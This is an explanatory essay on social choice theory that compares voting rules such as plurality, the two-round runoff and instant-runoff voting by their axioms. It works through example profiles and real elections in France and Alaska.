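# Comparing Voting Rules by Their Axioms, and Choosing One for AI Systems

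## Ballots, majorities and the properties used to judge voting rules

A voting rule is a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one choice. The most familiar is plurality, in which each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, but theorists and reformers have devised dozens of others. Social choice theory, the field that studies these rules, goes back to a dispute in eighteenth-century France between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over how to pick a winner from three or more candidates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, that dispute is still open. Theorists compare rules mainly by their *axioms*, which are precisely stated properties such as treating all voters alike. Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they train a model on the judgements of many people who disagree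 about which response is best. Whatever method combines those judgements acts as a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one.

An *option* is something people vote on, such as a candidate, a policy or an AI response. A *ballot* is what one voter submits, usually a ranking of the options from best to worst, though some rules use approvals or grades instead. A *profile* is the full list of ballots, though for most purposes only the number of voters with each ranking matters. A *voting rule* assigns one or more winning options to every possible profile. If there are several winners, they tie, and no fair rule can avoid every tie. For example, if the only two voters rank A and B in opposite orders, the ballots favour neither option, and a group that needs a single winner has to toss a coin or use an order of precedence.

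Much of the theory is based on comparing options two at a time. To find the *margin* of x over y, count the voters who prefer x to y and subtract those who prefer y to x. If the margin is positive, x beats y head to head. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other option head to head, and a *Condorcet loser* loses to every other option. A profile can have neither, because majority preferences can form a loop. Suppose three voters have the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Condorcet discovered that such a *majority cycle* can arise even though every voter's own ranking is consistent. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* shows how to build a cycle of any length by starting from one ranking and repeatedly moving the bottom option to the top to get the next ballot. With ten options and ten such ballots,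 whichever option wins, there is another option that nine of the ten voters prefer to it.

### Two options: May's theorem

With only two options, cycles are impossible and majority rule is hard to fault. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four modest conditions.

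Write $D_i = 1$ if voter $i$ prefers x to y, $-1$ if the voter prefers y to x, and $0$ if the voter is indifferent. A rule is then a function $f(D_1, \dots, D_n)$ whose value is $1$ when x wins, $-1$ when y wins and $0$ for a tie. The conditions are these:

- The rule is decisive: every profile has exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- It is anonymous: if voters exchange ballots among themselves, the result stays the same.
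- It is neutral: if every voter reverses their preference, the result reverses too, so $f(-D_1, \dots, -D_n) = -f(D_1, \dots, D_n)$.
- It is positively responsive: if x wins or ties, and then a voter shifts towards x while the others stay put, x wins outright.

The proof starts with the case where as many voters favour x as favour y. Reversing every ballot leaves those numbers unchanged, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same. Neutrality requires it to reverse, so the result must be a tie. If one voter then shifts towards x, positive responsiveness makes x win, and x keeps winning as its lead grows one step at a time. By neutrality the same holds for y, so the rule is majority rule.

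All four conditions are needed to single out majority rule. In *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a lecture with the same title as May's paper, Hansen (2009) drops each condition in turn and finds a different rule that meets the other three. Without anonymity, one voter's ballot could count twice. Without neutrality, x could need a two-thirds majority while y wins with anything over a third. Without positive responsiveness, the group could declare a tie whenever the voters are not unanimous, so a single dissenter among a thousand voters would block a decision. Without decisiveness, the group could adopt both x and y after an even split.

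Endriss (2021) points out in *Voting Rules and Characterisation Results* that this gives a better argument for majority rule, because anonymity and neutrality are easier to defend than majority rule itself. The defence still depends on the setting. Constitutions often require a supermajority for amendments because their drafters wanted to favour the status quo, which makes neutrality a fault for their purposes.

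May thought that the two-option case would settle cases with more options, since a group's choices could be built up from its preferences over each pair. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that this works only if the pairwise preferences never form a cycle. Arrow also observed, as Hansen recounts, that many rules, including plurality, satisfy all of May's conditions when there are more than two options. Those rules all agree with majority rule when there are two options but can disagree completely when there are more.

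### One profile, five winners

Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, asked students to name a winner from the ballots of 55 voters over five choices. A worksheet for the same kind of exercise, the University of Kentucky's *We Have a Winner!*, has this profile:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 18 | A D E C B |
| 12 | B E D C A |
| 10 | C B E D A |
| 9 | D C E B A |
| 4 | E B D C A |
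| 2 | E C D B A |

Plurality elects the option with the most first places. A wins with 18, against 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E. A two-round runoff holds a head-to-head vote between the two options with the most first places, A and B, and B wins by 37 to 18. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and moves its ballots to their next remaining choice. E, D and B drop out in turn, and C then beats A by 37 to 18. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot, and D wins with 136 points, against 134 for E, 107 for C, 101 for B and 72 for A. A Condorcet method elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Here it is E, which beats D by 28 to 27, B by 33 to 22, C by 36 to 19 and A by 37 to 18.

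So each of the five options wins under some reasonable rule. A, the plurality winner, is the Condorcet loser because it loses to each of the others by 18 to 37. The head-to-head results rank the options E, D, C, B, A, the reverse of the plurality order.

This profile is clearly contrived. E's victory over D depends on one voter, and D's Borda lead over E is two points out of 550. The case against A is stronger, since 37 of the 55 voters rank it last. But the general point still holds. In the American Mathematical Society's column, five procedures applied to a 55-voter election also produce five different winners, and each procedure has an appealing explanation. If all of them sound fair, we cannot use their explanations to choose between them. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, complained about supporters of the single transferable vote (the family that includes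 instant-runoff voting) who defended the details of the count directly, and urged people to pay more attention to a rule's properties and less to its procedure.

### The axioms

An axiom applies to every possible profile, so a rule violates it if even one profile, however unlikely, produces a result that breaks it. Showing that a rule violates an axiom therefore doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

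Two axioms concern equal treatment. *Anonymity* means that the result does not change if two voters swap ballots. A committee that lets its chair break ties violates it. *Neutrality* means that if two options swap places on every ballot, they also swap places in the result. The French electoral code violates neutrality slightly by settling exact ties in favour of the older candidate.

Some axioms apply to one profile at a time. The *Pareto property* rules out choosing y over x if every voter prefers x to y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the chair of a meeting can violate it by holding a series of majority votes. Three voters have the rankings B D C A, A B D C and C A B D. The chair puts A against B, then the winner against C, and then the winner of that vote against D. A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, each time by two votes to one. D is the final choice, although all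 three voters prefer B to D.

The *majority* axiom requires that an option win if more than half the voters rank it first. The Borda count fails it. If three voters rank A B C and two rank B C A, B scores 7 points and A only 6. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it chooses only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Condorcet consistency is stronger than the majority axiom, because an option that more than half the voters rank first beats every other option head to head. Plurality, the two-round runoff, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count are not Condorcet-consistent, since none of them elects E, the Condorcet winner, on the 55-voter profile. The *Condorcet loser* axiom requires only that a rule never elect the Condorcet loser. Plurality fails this axiom too, because it elects A, the Condorcet loser, on the same profile.

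The next group of properties compares results before and after a change in the ballots or the voters. *Monotonicity* means that moving a winner up some ballots, with nothing else changed, cannot make it lose. It is weaker than positive responsiveness because the winner may remain tied. The two-round runoff violates monotonicity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with 17 voters, 6 rank A B C, 5 C A B, 4 B C A and 2 B A C. A and B reach the second round, and A wins by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A to first place, B drops out instead of C, and C beats A by 9 to 8.

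*Reinforcement*, sometimes called consistency, requires that if two groups voting separately choose the same option, they also choose it when they pool their ballots. If there are ties, the pooled winners must be exactly the options that won in both groups. Plurality satisfies reinforcement because first-place votes add up across groups. The Coombs rule, which works like instant-runoff voting but removes the option with the most last places, violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two districts, of ten voters and five, that both elect B under Coombs but elect A when they vote together.

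*Participation* means that a voter never gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. A violation is called the *no-show paradox*. Endriss gives an example for the two-round runoff in which 25 voters rank A B C, 46 rank C A B and 24 rank B C A. B is eliminated in the first round, and C beats A by 70 to 25. If two of the A B C voters had stayed at home, A would have been eliminated instead and B would have beaten C by 47 to 46. Those two voters prefer B to C, so they got a worse result by voting honestly than they would have by staying at home.

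*Positive involvement* is weaker than participation. It requires only that adding a voter who ranks a winner first cannot make that winner lose. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) still lists many rules that fail it with just three options. One of them elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the plurality winner otherwise. Suppose there are ten voters, of whom 2 rank A B C, 2 rank A C B, 3 rank B C A and 3 rank C B A. B and C tie head to head, so there is no Condorcet winner, and A wins with 4 first places against 3 each for the others. If an eleventh voter then ranks A B C, that ballot breaks the tie between B and C. B now beats both A and C by 6 to 5 and replaces A as the winner.

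Woodall also introduced *later-no-harm*, which requires that ranking further options lower on a ballot cannot hurt those already ranked higher. The Borda count violates it on the 55-voter profile, where D beats E by 136 points to 134. If the two voters with the ranking E C D B A had listed only E and C, and unlisted options scored nothing, D would have finished on 132 points and E, their favourite, would have won.

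A voting rule satisfies *independence of clones* if adding clones of an option never changes whether any option outside the group of clones wins. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to one another. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, presented the axiom as a general protection against vote splitting, a weakness of plurality. If A leads B by 55 votes to 45 under plurality and a near-copy of A takes 25 of A's votes, B wins with 45. Real candidates are seldom exact clones, but similar candidates can also split the vote. Charles Martin, a Democrat, became governor of Oregon in 1934 with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 and 86,923 for two Republicans.

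Nearly all the common voting rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto property once ties are set aside, so these properties do little to distinguish between the rules. The disagreements among theorists are about the other properties.

### What a characterization theorem proves

A *characterization theorem* is a proof that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given set of axioms. Showing that the rule satisfies the axioms is usually routine, but the proof must also show that no other rule does. May's theorem is the model for such results, and several theorists have tried to extend it to three or more options.

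Attempts to extend May's theorem beyond two options have led to different rules. Robert Goodin and Christian List proved in 2006 that if each ballot can name only one option, May's axioms single out plurality for any number of options. Holliday and Pacuit instead assume that voters rank the options. To May's axioms they add positive involvement and a version of *immunity to spoilers*, which means that if A would win without B and beats B head to head, adding B cannot make A lose unless B wins. They prove that any rule for three options that satisfies these axioms and two further technical conditions must choose among the winners of minimax, a Condorcet method that elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

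The two results build on the same theorem but support rules that can elect different candidates. Suppose 1 voter ranks A B C, 7 rank A C B, 7 rank B C A and 6 rank C B A. Plurality elects A, with 8 first places, while minimax elects C, which beats both A and B by 13 to 8. The results don't contradict each other, because their proofs start from different ballots and different axioms. Anyone choosing between plurality and minimax has to argue about which ballots and axioms to use.

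A characterization theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the rule, and that anyone who rejects the rule must give up at least one axiom. It does not show whether the axioms are worth having, a question Holliday and Pacuit explicitly leave for another occasion. There may also be no rule that satisfies every axiom on an attractive list. Arrow's theorem, the best-known example, shows that with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can handle every profile, respect unanimous preferences, order each pair of options solely by how voters rank that pair, and avoid making one voter a dictator.

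## Plurality and the two-round runoff

Plurality counts only each voter's first choice, and most of its strengths and weaknesses follow from this. A ballot needs only one name. A voter who ranks the options A B C D and one who ranks them A D C B have the same effect on the count, although they disagree about every pair that excludes A.

An option's plurality total is the same whether the voters who don't rank it first rank it second or last. With three options, just over a third of the first places can be enough to win, and with ten options, just over a tenth. If all the other voters rank such a winner last, it is the Condorcet loser, as A was in the 55-voter profile.

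Vote splitting also happens because each voter has only one first place to give. Similar options take first places from each other, and an option with no chance of winning can decide which of the others wins. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) shows that, if voters' rankings must come from a restricted set, removing a losing option is certain to leave the plurality winner in place only when no more than two options ever come first in that set. FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked ballots, notes in its guide *Comparing single-winner voting methods* that supporters of minor candidates often respond to vote splitting by voting for a front-runner. Plurality totals can therefore understate how many people like a minor candidate best.

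Several paradoxes cannot occur under plurality. Moving the winner up a ballot either gives it another first place or changes nothing, so the rule is monotonic. An additional ballot adds a vote only for the voter's favourite, so nobody gets a worse result by turning out, and the rule satisfies participation. It satisfies later-no-harm because lower rankings have no effect, and it also satisfies reinforcement.

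### The axioms that single out plurality

Richelson proved in 1978 that plurality is the only rule that satisfies a set of five axioms. *A simple characterization of plurality rule* (Ching, 1996) showed that one of them, a technical continuity condition, was unnecessary. The other four are anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and *independence of dominated options*. The last axiom says that removing a dominated option does not change the result. An option is dominated if there is another option that every voter prefers to it.

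The first three axioms leave only scoring rules, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. A small example shows why adding the fourth leaves only plurality, and *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) uses a general version of it. Let first, second and third place on a ballot be worth $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ points. Two voters with the rankings x y and y x produce a tie. If a new option z is added directly below x on both ballots, the rankings become x z y and y x z. Both voters prefer x to z, so z is dominated and x and y must still tie. But x has $s_1 + s_2$ points and y has $s_1 + s_3$, so $s_2 = s_3$. Since z must also lose to x, $s_1$ must be greater than $s_3$, which means that only first places count.

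The Borda count also violates independence of dominated options. In Goto's example, two voters rank x above y and three rank y above x, so y wins. If every voter then ranks a new option immediately below x, x beats y by 7 points to 6. Supporters of Borda therefore have to reject this axiom, even though it looks harmless. Supporters of runoffs or Condorcet methods can reject reinforcement instead, in which case the theorem gives them no reason to prefer plurality.

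Goto also shows that a weaker condition is enough to single out plurality. It requires only that the set of winners stay the same when a clone is added that every voter ranks immediately below the original. Plurality meets this condition because such a clone takes no first places from the original. Plurality is the standard example of a rule that clones disrupt, but this happens only when some voters prefer the clone, and other scoring rules are no safer in that case. Goto considers clones that a fixed share of voters, more than none and less than all, rank below the original. Once there can be four or more options, the only scoring rule that always keeps the same winners among the original options is the useless one that gives every place equal points.

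Plurality is also the only scoring rule that always elects an option ranked first by more than half the voters. Lepelley proved this in 1992, and Heckelman (2020), in *Characterizing plurality using the majoritarian condition*, gives a new proof. The reason is easy to see. Suppose $k+1$ voters rank x first and y second, while $k$ voters rank y first and x last. If last place is worth $s_m$ points, x's lead over y is

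$$(s_1 - s_2) - k(s_2 - s_m).$$

If second place is worth more than last place, this lead becomes negative when $k$ is large enough, and y wins against the wishes of a majority. The same argument applies to every other place between first and last. However, Heckelman finds that the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, protects majorities in a wider range of small groups than Borda does.

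This guarantee helps only a majority that agrees on a single favourite. A majority that splits its votes between two similar options can still lose to an option it ranks last. A second round of voting is the most common remedy.

### What the second round repairs and what it costs

In the first round of a two-round runoff, each voter names one option. An option with more than half the votes wins at once. Otherwise, everyone votes again in a second round between the two options with the most votes, and the majority decides.

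If the same people vote in both rounds and do not change their minds, a Condorcet loser cannot win this final, because it loses to every possible opponent. The Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Scrutin des 5 et 19 décembre 1965* covers the nine French presidential elections from 1965 to 2012, all of which went to a second round. In three of them, in 1974, 1981 and 1995, the leader after the first round lost. Plurality would have elected that leader each time on the same first-round votes, although people might have voted differently in a single-round election.

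The drawback of a runoff is that the result depends on which candidates reach the final. Extra support for the winner can change its opponent in the final to a stronger one, which then beats it. *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002) counts this failure of monotonicity among the "egregious anomalies" that a voting procedure should avoid. The no-show paradox also occurs because the result depends on who reaches the final.

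The two-round runoff also fails reinforcement. In one district of 13 voters, 6 rank B first, 4 rank A first, and 3 rank C first with A second. C is eliminated, and A beats B by 7 to 6. In a second district, 6 voters rank C first, 4 rank A first, and 3 rank B first with A second, so B is eliminated and A beats C by 7 to 6. If the two districts vote together, B and C have 9 first places each and A has 8, so A is eliminated in the first round despite winning each district separately.

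The second round also doesn't help an option that many people like but few rank first. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 35 rank A first, 34 rank B first and 31 rank C first, and that everyone who ranks A or B first ranks C second. C would beat A by 65 to 35 and B by 66 to 34, but C comes third in the first round and is eliminated. Vote splitting can also still affect who reaches the second round. If C's supporters divide between C and a similar candidate, C is even less likely to qualify.

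Most runoff elections do not collect rankings, so it is hard to say how often this happens. FairVote simulated two-round runoffs using ballots from nearly 500 American ranked-choice elections, and reports that the runoffs usually elected the Condorcet winner. It identified two elections in which instant-runoff voting elected a Condorcet winner who was third in first choices and would have missed a two-candidate final.

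### France in 2002

The best-known case of a major candidate missing the runoff is the French presidential election of 2002. Sixteen candidates stood, more than in any of the other eight elections in the official record. The Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, came third, behind President Jacques Chirac and Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front. The table groups the other thirteen candidates by the side of politics where commentators usually place them.

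| First round, 21 April 2002 | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jacques Chirac | 5,665,855 | 19.9% |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen | 4,804,713 | 16.9% |
| Lionel Jospin | 4,610,113 | 16.2% |
| Seven other candidates of the left | 7,608,472 | 26.7% |
| Six other candidates of the centre and right | 5,809,318 | 20.4% |

Jospin missed the runoff by 194,600 votes. Two weeks later Chirac beat Le Pen by 82.2% to 17.8%. Le Pen gained about 720,000 votes between the rounds, while Chirac gained almost 20 million.

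Le Pen reached the final with a sixth of the vote, and a large majority of those who voted in the second round preferred Chirac. If 2.6% of the people who voted for the seven other left-wing candidates had chosen Jospin instead, he would have finished second and reached the final in Le Pen's place. But the ballots did not record second choices, so we can only infer how Jospin would have done against either finalist.

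Many people have made that inference. A speaker whose remarks appear on openparliament.ca, a record of Canadian parliamentary debates, argued that ranked ballots would have put Jospin ahead of Le Pen because so many voters had backed other left-wing parties. That is plausible, but it assumes that those voters would have ranked Jospin next. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French think tank, noted that people generally saw a greater distance between Jospin and the Trotskyist Arlette Laguiller, who won 5.7%, than between Jospin and Chirac. The far right also split its vote, with Bruno Mégret, a former ally of Le Pen, taking 667,026 votes. If all of those had gone to Le Pen, Jospin would have needed about 11% of the other left-wing votes to catch up.

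First-round votes may not show people's first choices. Cayrol (2002), in *The 2002 French Elections*, wrote that voters misjudged the effect of their votes. Some who wanted Jospin as president may have voted for a smaller party because they assumed he would reach the runoff.

Jospin would probably have beaten Le Pen in a runoff, since few people came over to Le Pen in the second round. But Jospin and the other left-wing candidates together won only 43% of the first-round vote, so he would have needed votes from the centre and right. The official results don't show whether Jospin would have beaten Chirac. If he wouldn't have, Chirac may have been the Condorcet winner, in which case the runoff elected the right person despite a misleading first round.

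In one experiment, Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten asked voters in two towns to mark every candidate they approved of, which gave more information than the official ballots. According to *The 2002 French Approval Voting study*, an account on a website that promotes a rival voting method, Chirac came first with 36.7% approval and Le Pen fourth with 25.1%. Two towns are weak evidence about a whole country, but the result fits the view that Le Pen's place in the runoff owed much to how the other votes were divided.

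### The case for each rule

Some arguments for plurality start by assuming that only voters' first choices count. Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, assume that each voter names one option. A characterization by Sekiguchi, which *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) builds on, includes an axiom called tops-only, under which nothing below first place may affect the result. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, objects to an earlier result of this type because rules such as Borda cannot be defined on ballots that name only one option, so they cannot be compared with plurality. Anyone relying on these arguments needs a separate reason for collecting so little information.

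Sato's *Informational requirements of social choice rules* measures how much information a rule requires by counting the different messages each voter might have to send and adding these numbers up. With five options, a plurality voter has 5 possible messages, while a voter who ranks all the options has 120. Sato proves that no rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity and the Pareto property requires fewer messages than plurality. Any other such rule that requires as few always includes the plurality winners among its own winners, so plurality leaves the fewest ties to settle. For example, one less decisive rule declares a tie among all options with at least one vote.

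The strength of this argument depends on how difficult it is to collect and count voters' preferences. Sato had in mind choices made without electronic equipment, where longer ballots take more time to count and lead to more mistakes. If a computer collects and counts the rankings, the main difficulty left is ranking the options, which still takes considerable effort when there are many.

The runoff requires only a little more information from voters than plurality does, one name in each round. As of Merlin's 2003 survey, nobody had found a characterization of this rule, which is used to elect the French president. Sato (2016), in *Informational requirements of social choice rules to avoid the Condorcet loser*, provided one by adding the requirement that a rule never elect the Condorcet loser. The rules that require the least information then lead to either plurality or the two-round runoff,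 depending on the numbers of voters and options. (Sato's conditions include a form of monotonicity, which must be weaker than the usual one because the runoff violates the usual one.) The runoff is also robust to incomplete rankings, though this does not make its winner a better choice. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) compared the winners that four rules chose from shortened ballots with the winners they chose from full ones. The runoff picked the same winner 86% of the time, against 79% to 82% for the other three.

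A stronger argument for the runoff is that people vote twice. *Approval with Runoff* (2022) suggests this may be the main reason the runoff is the most common rule for presidential elections. Voters see the first-round results and have a week or two to compare the two finalists. Eliminated candidates can bargain over their support, and the finalists may change their platforms in response. The paper proposes keeping the second round but choosing the finalists with approval ballots, so voters can support several candidates in the first round.

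Different people may also vote in the second round. In France in 2002, turnout rose from 71.6% to 79.7% between the rounds. In 1969, when the Communist Jacques Duclos narrowly missed the runoff, leaving two candidates of the centre and right, turnout fell from 77.6% to 68.9%, and the share of blank and spoiled ballots rose from 1.3% to 6.4%.

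## Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting asks each voter for a ranking and uses the rankings to hold several rounds of elimination without calling anyone back to the polls. In the United States most people call it ranked-choice voting. Alaska and Maine use it for statewide elections, and San Francisco and Minneapolis for city ones. The count repeats three steps:

1. Count each ballot for its highest-ranked option among those still in the race.
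2. If one option has more than half of these ballots, it wins.
3. Otherwise, remove the option with the fewest ballots and return to step 1.

If a voter ranks only some of the options and all of them go out, the ballot stops counting.

With three options, instant-runoff voting elects the same winner as a two-round runoff if the same people vote in both rounds and don't change their preferences. With more options, the two rules can elect different winners, as they do on the 55-voter profile, because instant-runoff voting removes one option at a time, while the two-round runoff removes all but two at once.

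### How extra support can backfire

The first two rows of this table show the 17-voter monotonicity example again, this time counted by instant-runoff voting. The last two show a no-show paradox.

| Ballots | First round | Goes out | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 A B C, 5 C A B, 4 B C A, 2 B A C | A 6, B 6, C 5 | C | A beats B, 11 to 6 |
| The last two voters move A to first place | A 8, C 5, B 4 | B | C beats A, 9 to 8 |
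| 3 A B C, 4 B C A, 5 C A B | C 5, B 4, A 3 | A | B beats C, 7 to 5 |
| Two more A B C voters turn out | A 5, C 5, B 4 | B | C beats A, 9 to 5 |

In the monotonicity example, C beats A head to head by 9 to 8 both before and after the change. A wins before the change only because C is eliminated before the two meet. When two voters move A to the top, B loses two first-place votes and is eliminated instead, so A faces C and loses.

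In the no-show example, the two new voters prefer B to C, and their ballots increase B's head-to-head lead over C from 7–5 to 9–5. But the same ballots lift A above B in the first round, so B is eliminated and C, the new voters' last choice, wins. They would have got a better result by not voting, because B would have won.

As in the two-round runoff, both failures occur because a small change in the ballots changes which option is eliminated, and therefore which options remain in the next round.

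Instant-runoff voting does satisfy positive involvement. An additional ballot that ranks the winner first adds one to the winner's count in every round and doesn't change the other counts, so the same options are eliminated in the same order. The winner is at risk only when existing voters switch to it from another option, as in the monotonicity example, or when new voters rank another option first, as in the no-show example.

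The result can depend on many such contests. Rosenman and Liang (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, calculate that finding the winner can require five margins with three options, 17 with four and 49 with five. One of their examples is the final Data for Progress poll of the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York, which had Kathryn Garcia and Maya Wiley level behind Eric Adams with three candidates left. In the poll, Adams beat Wiley 54% to 46% if Garcia was eliminated, but Garcia beat Adams 52% to 48% if Wiley was eliminated. In the real count, Wiley was eliminated and Adams beat Garcia by 0.8 percentage points.

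### Winning both halves and losing the whole

Reinforcement fails for the same reason. If two groups of voters eliminate the options in the same order, their shared winner also wins when they pool their ballots. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) therefore searched real elections with three remaining candidates for ways to split the ballots into two groups that eliminate different candidates.

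One of their examples is the 2022 election for Alaska's state Senate District E. Cathy Giessel won it, but they found a division of the ballots in which Roger Holland wins both parts:

| Ballots | Cacy | Giessel | Holland | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 486 | 624 | 504 | Holland beats Giessel, 737 to 735 |
| Second group | 5,035 | 5,029 | 5,031 | Holland beats Cacy, 6,887 to 6,337 |
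| All ballots | 5,521 | 5,653 | 5,535 | Giessel beats Holland, 7,883 to 5,953 |

Holland has little reason to complain about this, because McCune and Wilson chose the groups to produce the failure, and the voters in each group have no known connection. The failure is more troubling when the groups are geographical. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Nick Resnick lost the district as a whole, but he would have won both the two northernmost precincts and the rest of the district if those two parts had been counted separately.

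Even so, a reinforcement failure does not mean that the wrong candidate won. Cashman won a 2023 Minneapolis council election with the most first choices and beat both rivals head to head, yet the ballots can be divided into two groups so that the runner-up wins both. The failure still complicates counting. Under plurality, officials can add up precinct totals, but under instant-runoff voting they must combine the full rankings from all precincts before they can find the winner.

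### Alaska in August 2022

Alaska first used instant-runoff voting in a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives in August 2022. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, the former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. McCune and Wilson give the ballots:

| First choice | Peltola second | Palin second | Begich second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
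| Peltola | – | 4,647 | 47,419 | 23,733 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 3,659 | – | 34,078 | 21,237 | 58,974 |
| Begich | 15,478 | 27,070 | – | 11,262 | 53,810 |

Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. But the same ballots show that Begich would have beaten Peltola head to head by 87,888 to 79,458, and Palin by 101,229 to 63,621. Instant-runoff voting therefore eliminated the Condorcet winner, Begich, and left the Condorcet loser, Palin, in the final round.

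These figures leave out the 21,237 people who named only Palin, since they expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola. About 70% of them would have had to prefer Peltola to overturn Begich's lead. That is unlikely, because the Palin voters who gave a second choice favoured Begich by more than nine to one.

The election also showed both failures from the 17-voter and 12-voter examples. Suppose 5,200 of the people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home. Palin would have been eliminated by 36 votes, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 82,688 to 79,458. By turning out, those voters helped to elect their last choice. Or suppose 5,200 of the people who named only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would again have been eliminated, and Peltola, despite her extra support, would have lost to Begich by 87,888 to 84,658.

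Begich missed the final round by about 5,200 votes out of 189,000. When Rosenman and Liang drew random samples of the ballots and counted each sample as an election, Begich won more often than either rival in the smallest samples. Peltola became the most frequent winner only when the samples reached about 50 ballots.

### Two candidates named Dan Sullivan

In November 2026 Alaskans rejected a proposal to repeal the system for the second time in two years. The unofficial count was 53.5% to 46.5% (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Two candidates named Dan Sullivan were on the Senate ballot in the same election, the Republican senator and an independent. NPR's *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries* (2026) reports that opponents of the system called the independent a spoiler recruited by Democrats, which Democrats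 denied.

The two Dan Sullivans were not clones under the formal definition, which requires every voter to rank the two next to each other. *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?* (Hutchinson, 2026), a FairVote article, reports that 34% of the independent Sullivan's voters ranked Peltola, the Democratic candidate, above Senator Sullivan. Those ballots place Peltola between the two Sullivans, and one such ballot is enough to violate the definition.

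Before the election, Oberstaedt (2026) wrote in *Dan Sullivan faces Dan Sullivan for Alaska Senate seat*, also for FairVote, that ranking lets people choose among candidates, even two with the same name, without fear of splitting the vote. This is true for voters who rank both Sullivans above Peltola. But ranking doesn't help a voter who wants the senator, marks the independent Sullivan by mistake and ranks nobody else, because that ballot stops counting when he is eliminated. The claim also doesn't apply to Alaska's primary, in which each voter picks one candidate and the top four advance.

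The second Sullivan made no difference to the count. Peltola won 50.1% of first choices, so Alaska held no elimination rounds. Gooding (2026) reports in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* that Peltola led the senator by 12,521 votes and that the independent received 4,765.

### What elimination protects

Instant-runoff voting handles true clones well. Suppose B has several clones. B and its clones split the votes B would have had alone, but when one of them is eliminated, its ballots pass to another, because every voter ranks them together. The last one left therefore has all of those votes. The counts for the other options are the same as if B had no clones, so, ties aside, they are eliminated in the same order. Goto's result on plurality shows that no useful scoring rule can protect the winners from clones in a single count, but repeated plurality counts can.

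In 2014, Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that instant-runoff voting is the only *runoff scoring rule* that satisfies independence of clones. Runoff scoring rules score the remaining options by their positions on the ballots, remove the one with the lowest score and repeat. Elimination by Borda score and the Coombs rule also belong to this family.

The Coombs rule shows what can go wrong with other scores. Suppose five voters prefer A to B and four prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add C, a clone of B, so that three voters rank A B C, two rank A C B and four rank B C A. If the rule keeps removing the option with the most last places until one is left, it removes A first, because A has four last places, C has three and B has two. B then wins, although five of the nine voters rank A first. The clones split the five last places that B used to receive alone, which leaves A with the most.

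The theorem compares instant-runoff voting only with other runoff scoring rules. Some Condorcet methods also satisfy independence of clones, so that axiom alone is not a reason to choose instant-runoff voting over them.

Elimination also protects a majority whose first choices are split among several candidates, which plurality and the two-round runoff do not always do. Suppose three left-wing candidates have 19, 18 and 17 first places, and two right-wing candidates have 24 and 22. If every left-wing voter ranks all three left-wing candidates above the other two, 54 of the 100 voters want a left-wing winner. Plurality elects a right-wing candidate, and the two-round runoff holds a final between the two right-wing candidates. Under instant-runoff voting, the votes of each defeated left-wing candidate transfer to the remaining left-wing candidates, until one of the three has all 54.

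A Condorcet loser cannot win, for the same reason as in the two-round runoff. In Alaska, Palin could reach the final round but could not have beaten either rival in it.

### Later-no-harm and the Condorcet winner

Instant-runoff voting satisfies later-no-harm because a lower ranking has no effect until every option ranked above it has been eliminated. A voter can therefore add a second choice without hurting the first choice's chances.

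No Condorcet-consistent rule can offer this guarantee. Suppose that, among nine voters, one ranks A B C, one B C A and one C A B, while two list only A, two only B and two only C. As usual, an option on a ballot counts as preferred to any option left off it. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 3, so there is no Condorcet winner and the rule may choose any of the three.

Suppose the rule chooses A. If the two voters who named only A add C as their second choice, C still beats A by 4 to 3 and also beats B by 5 to 4. C is now the Condorcet winner, so the rule must elect C. The two voters have made their favourite lose by naming a second choice. The three options have symmetric positions in the profile, so the same argument works if the rule first chooses B or C. If B wins, the two voters who named only B add A, and if C wins, the two who named only C add B.

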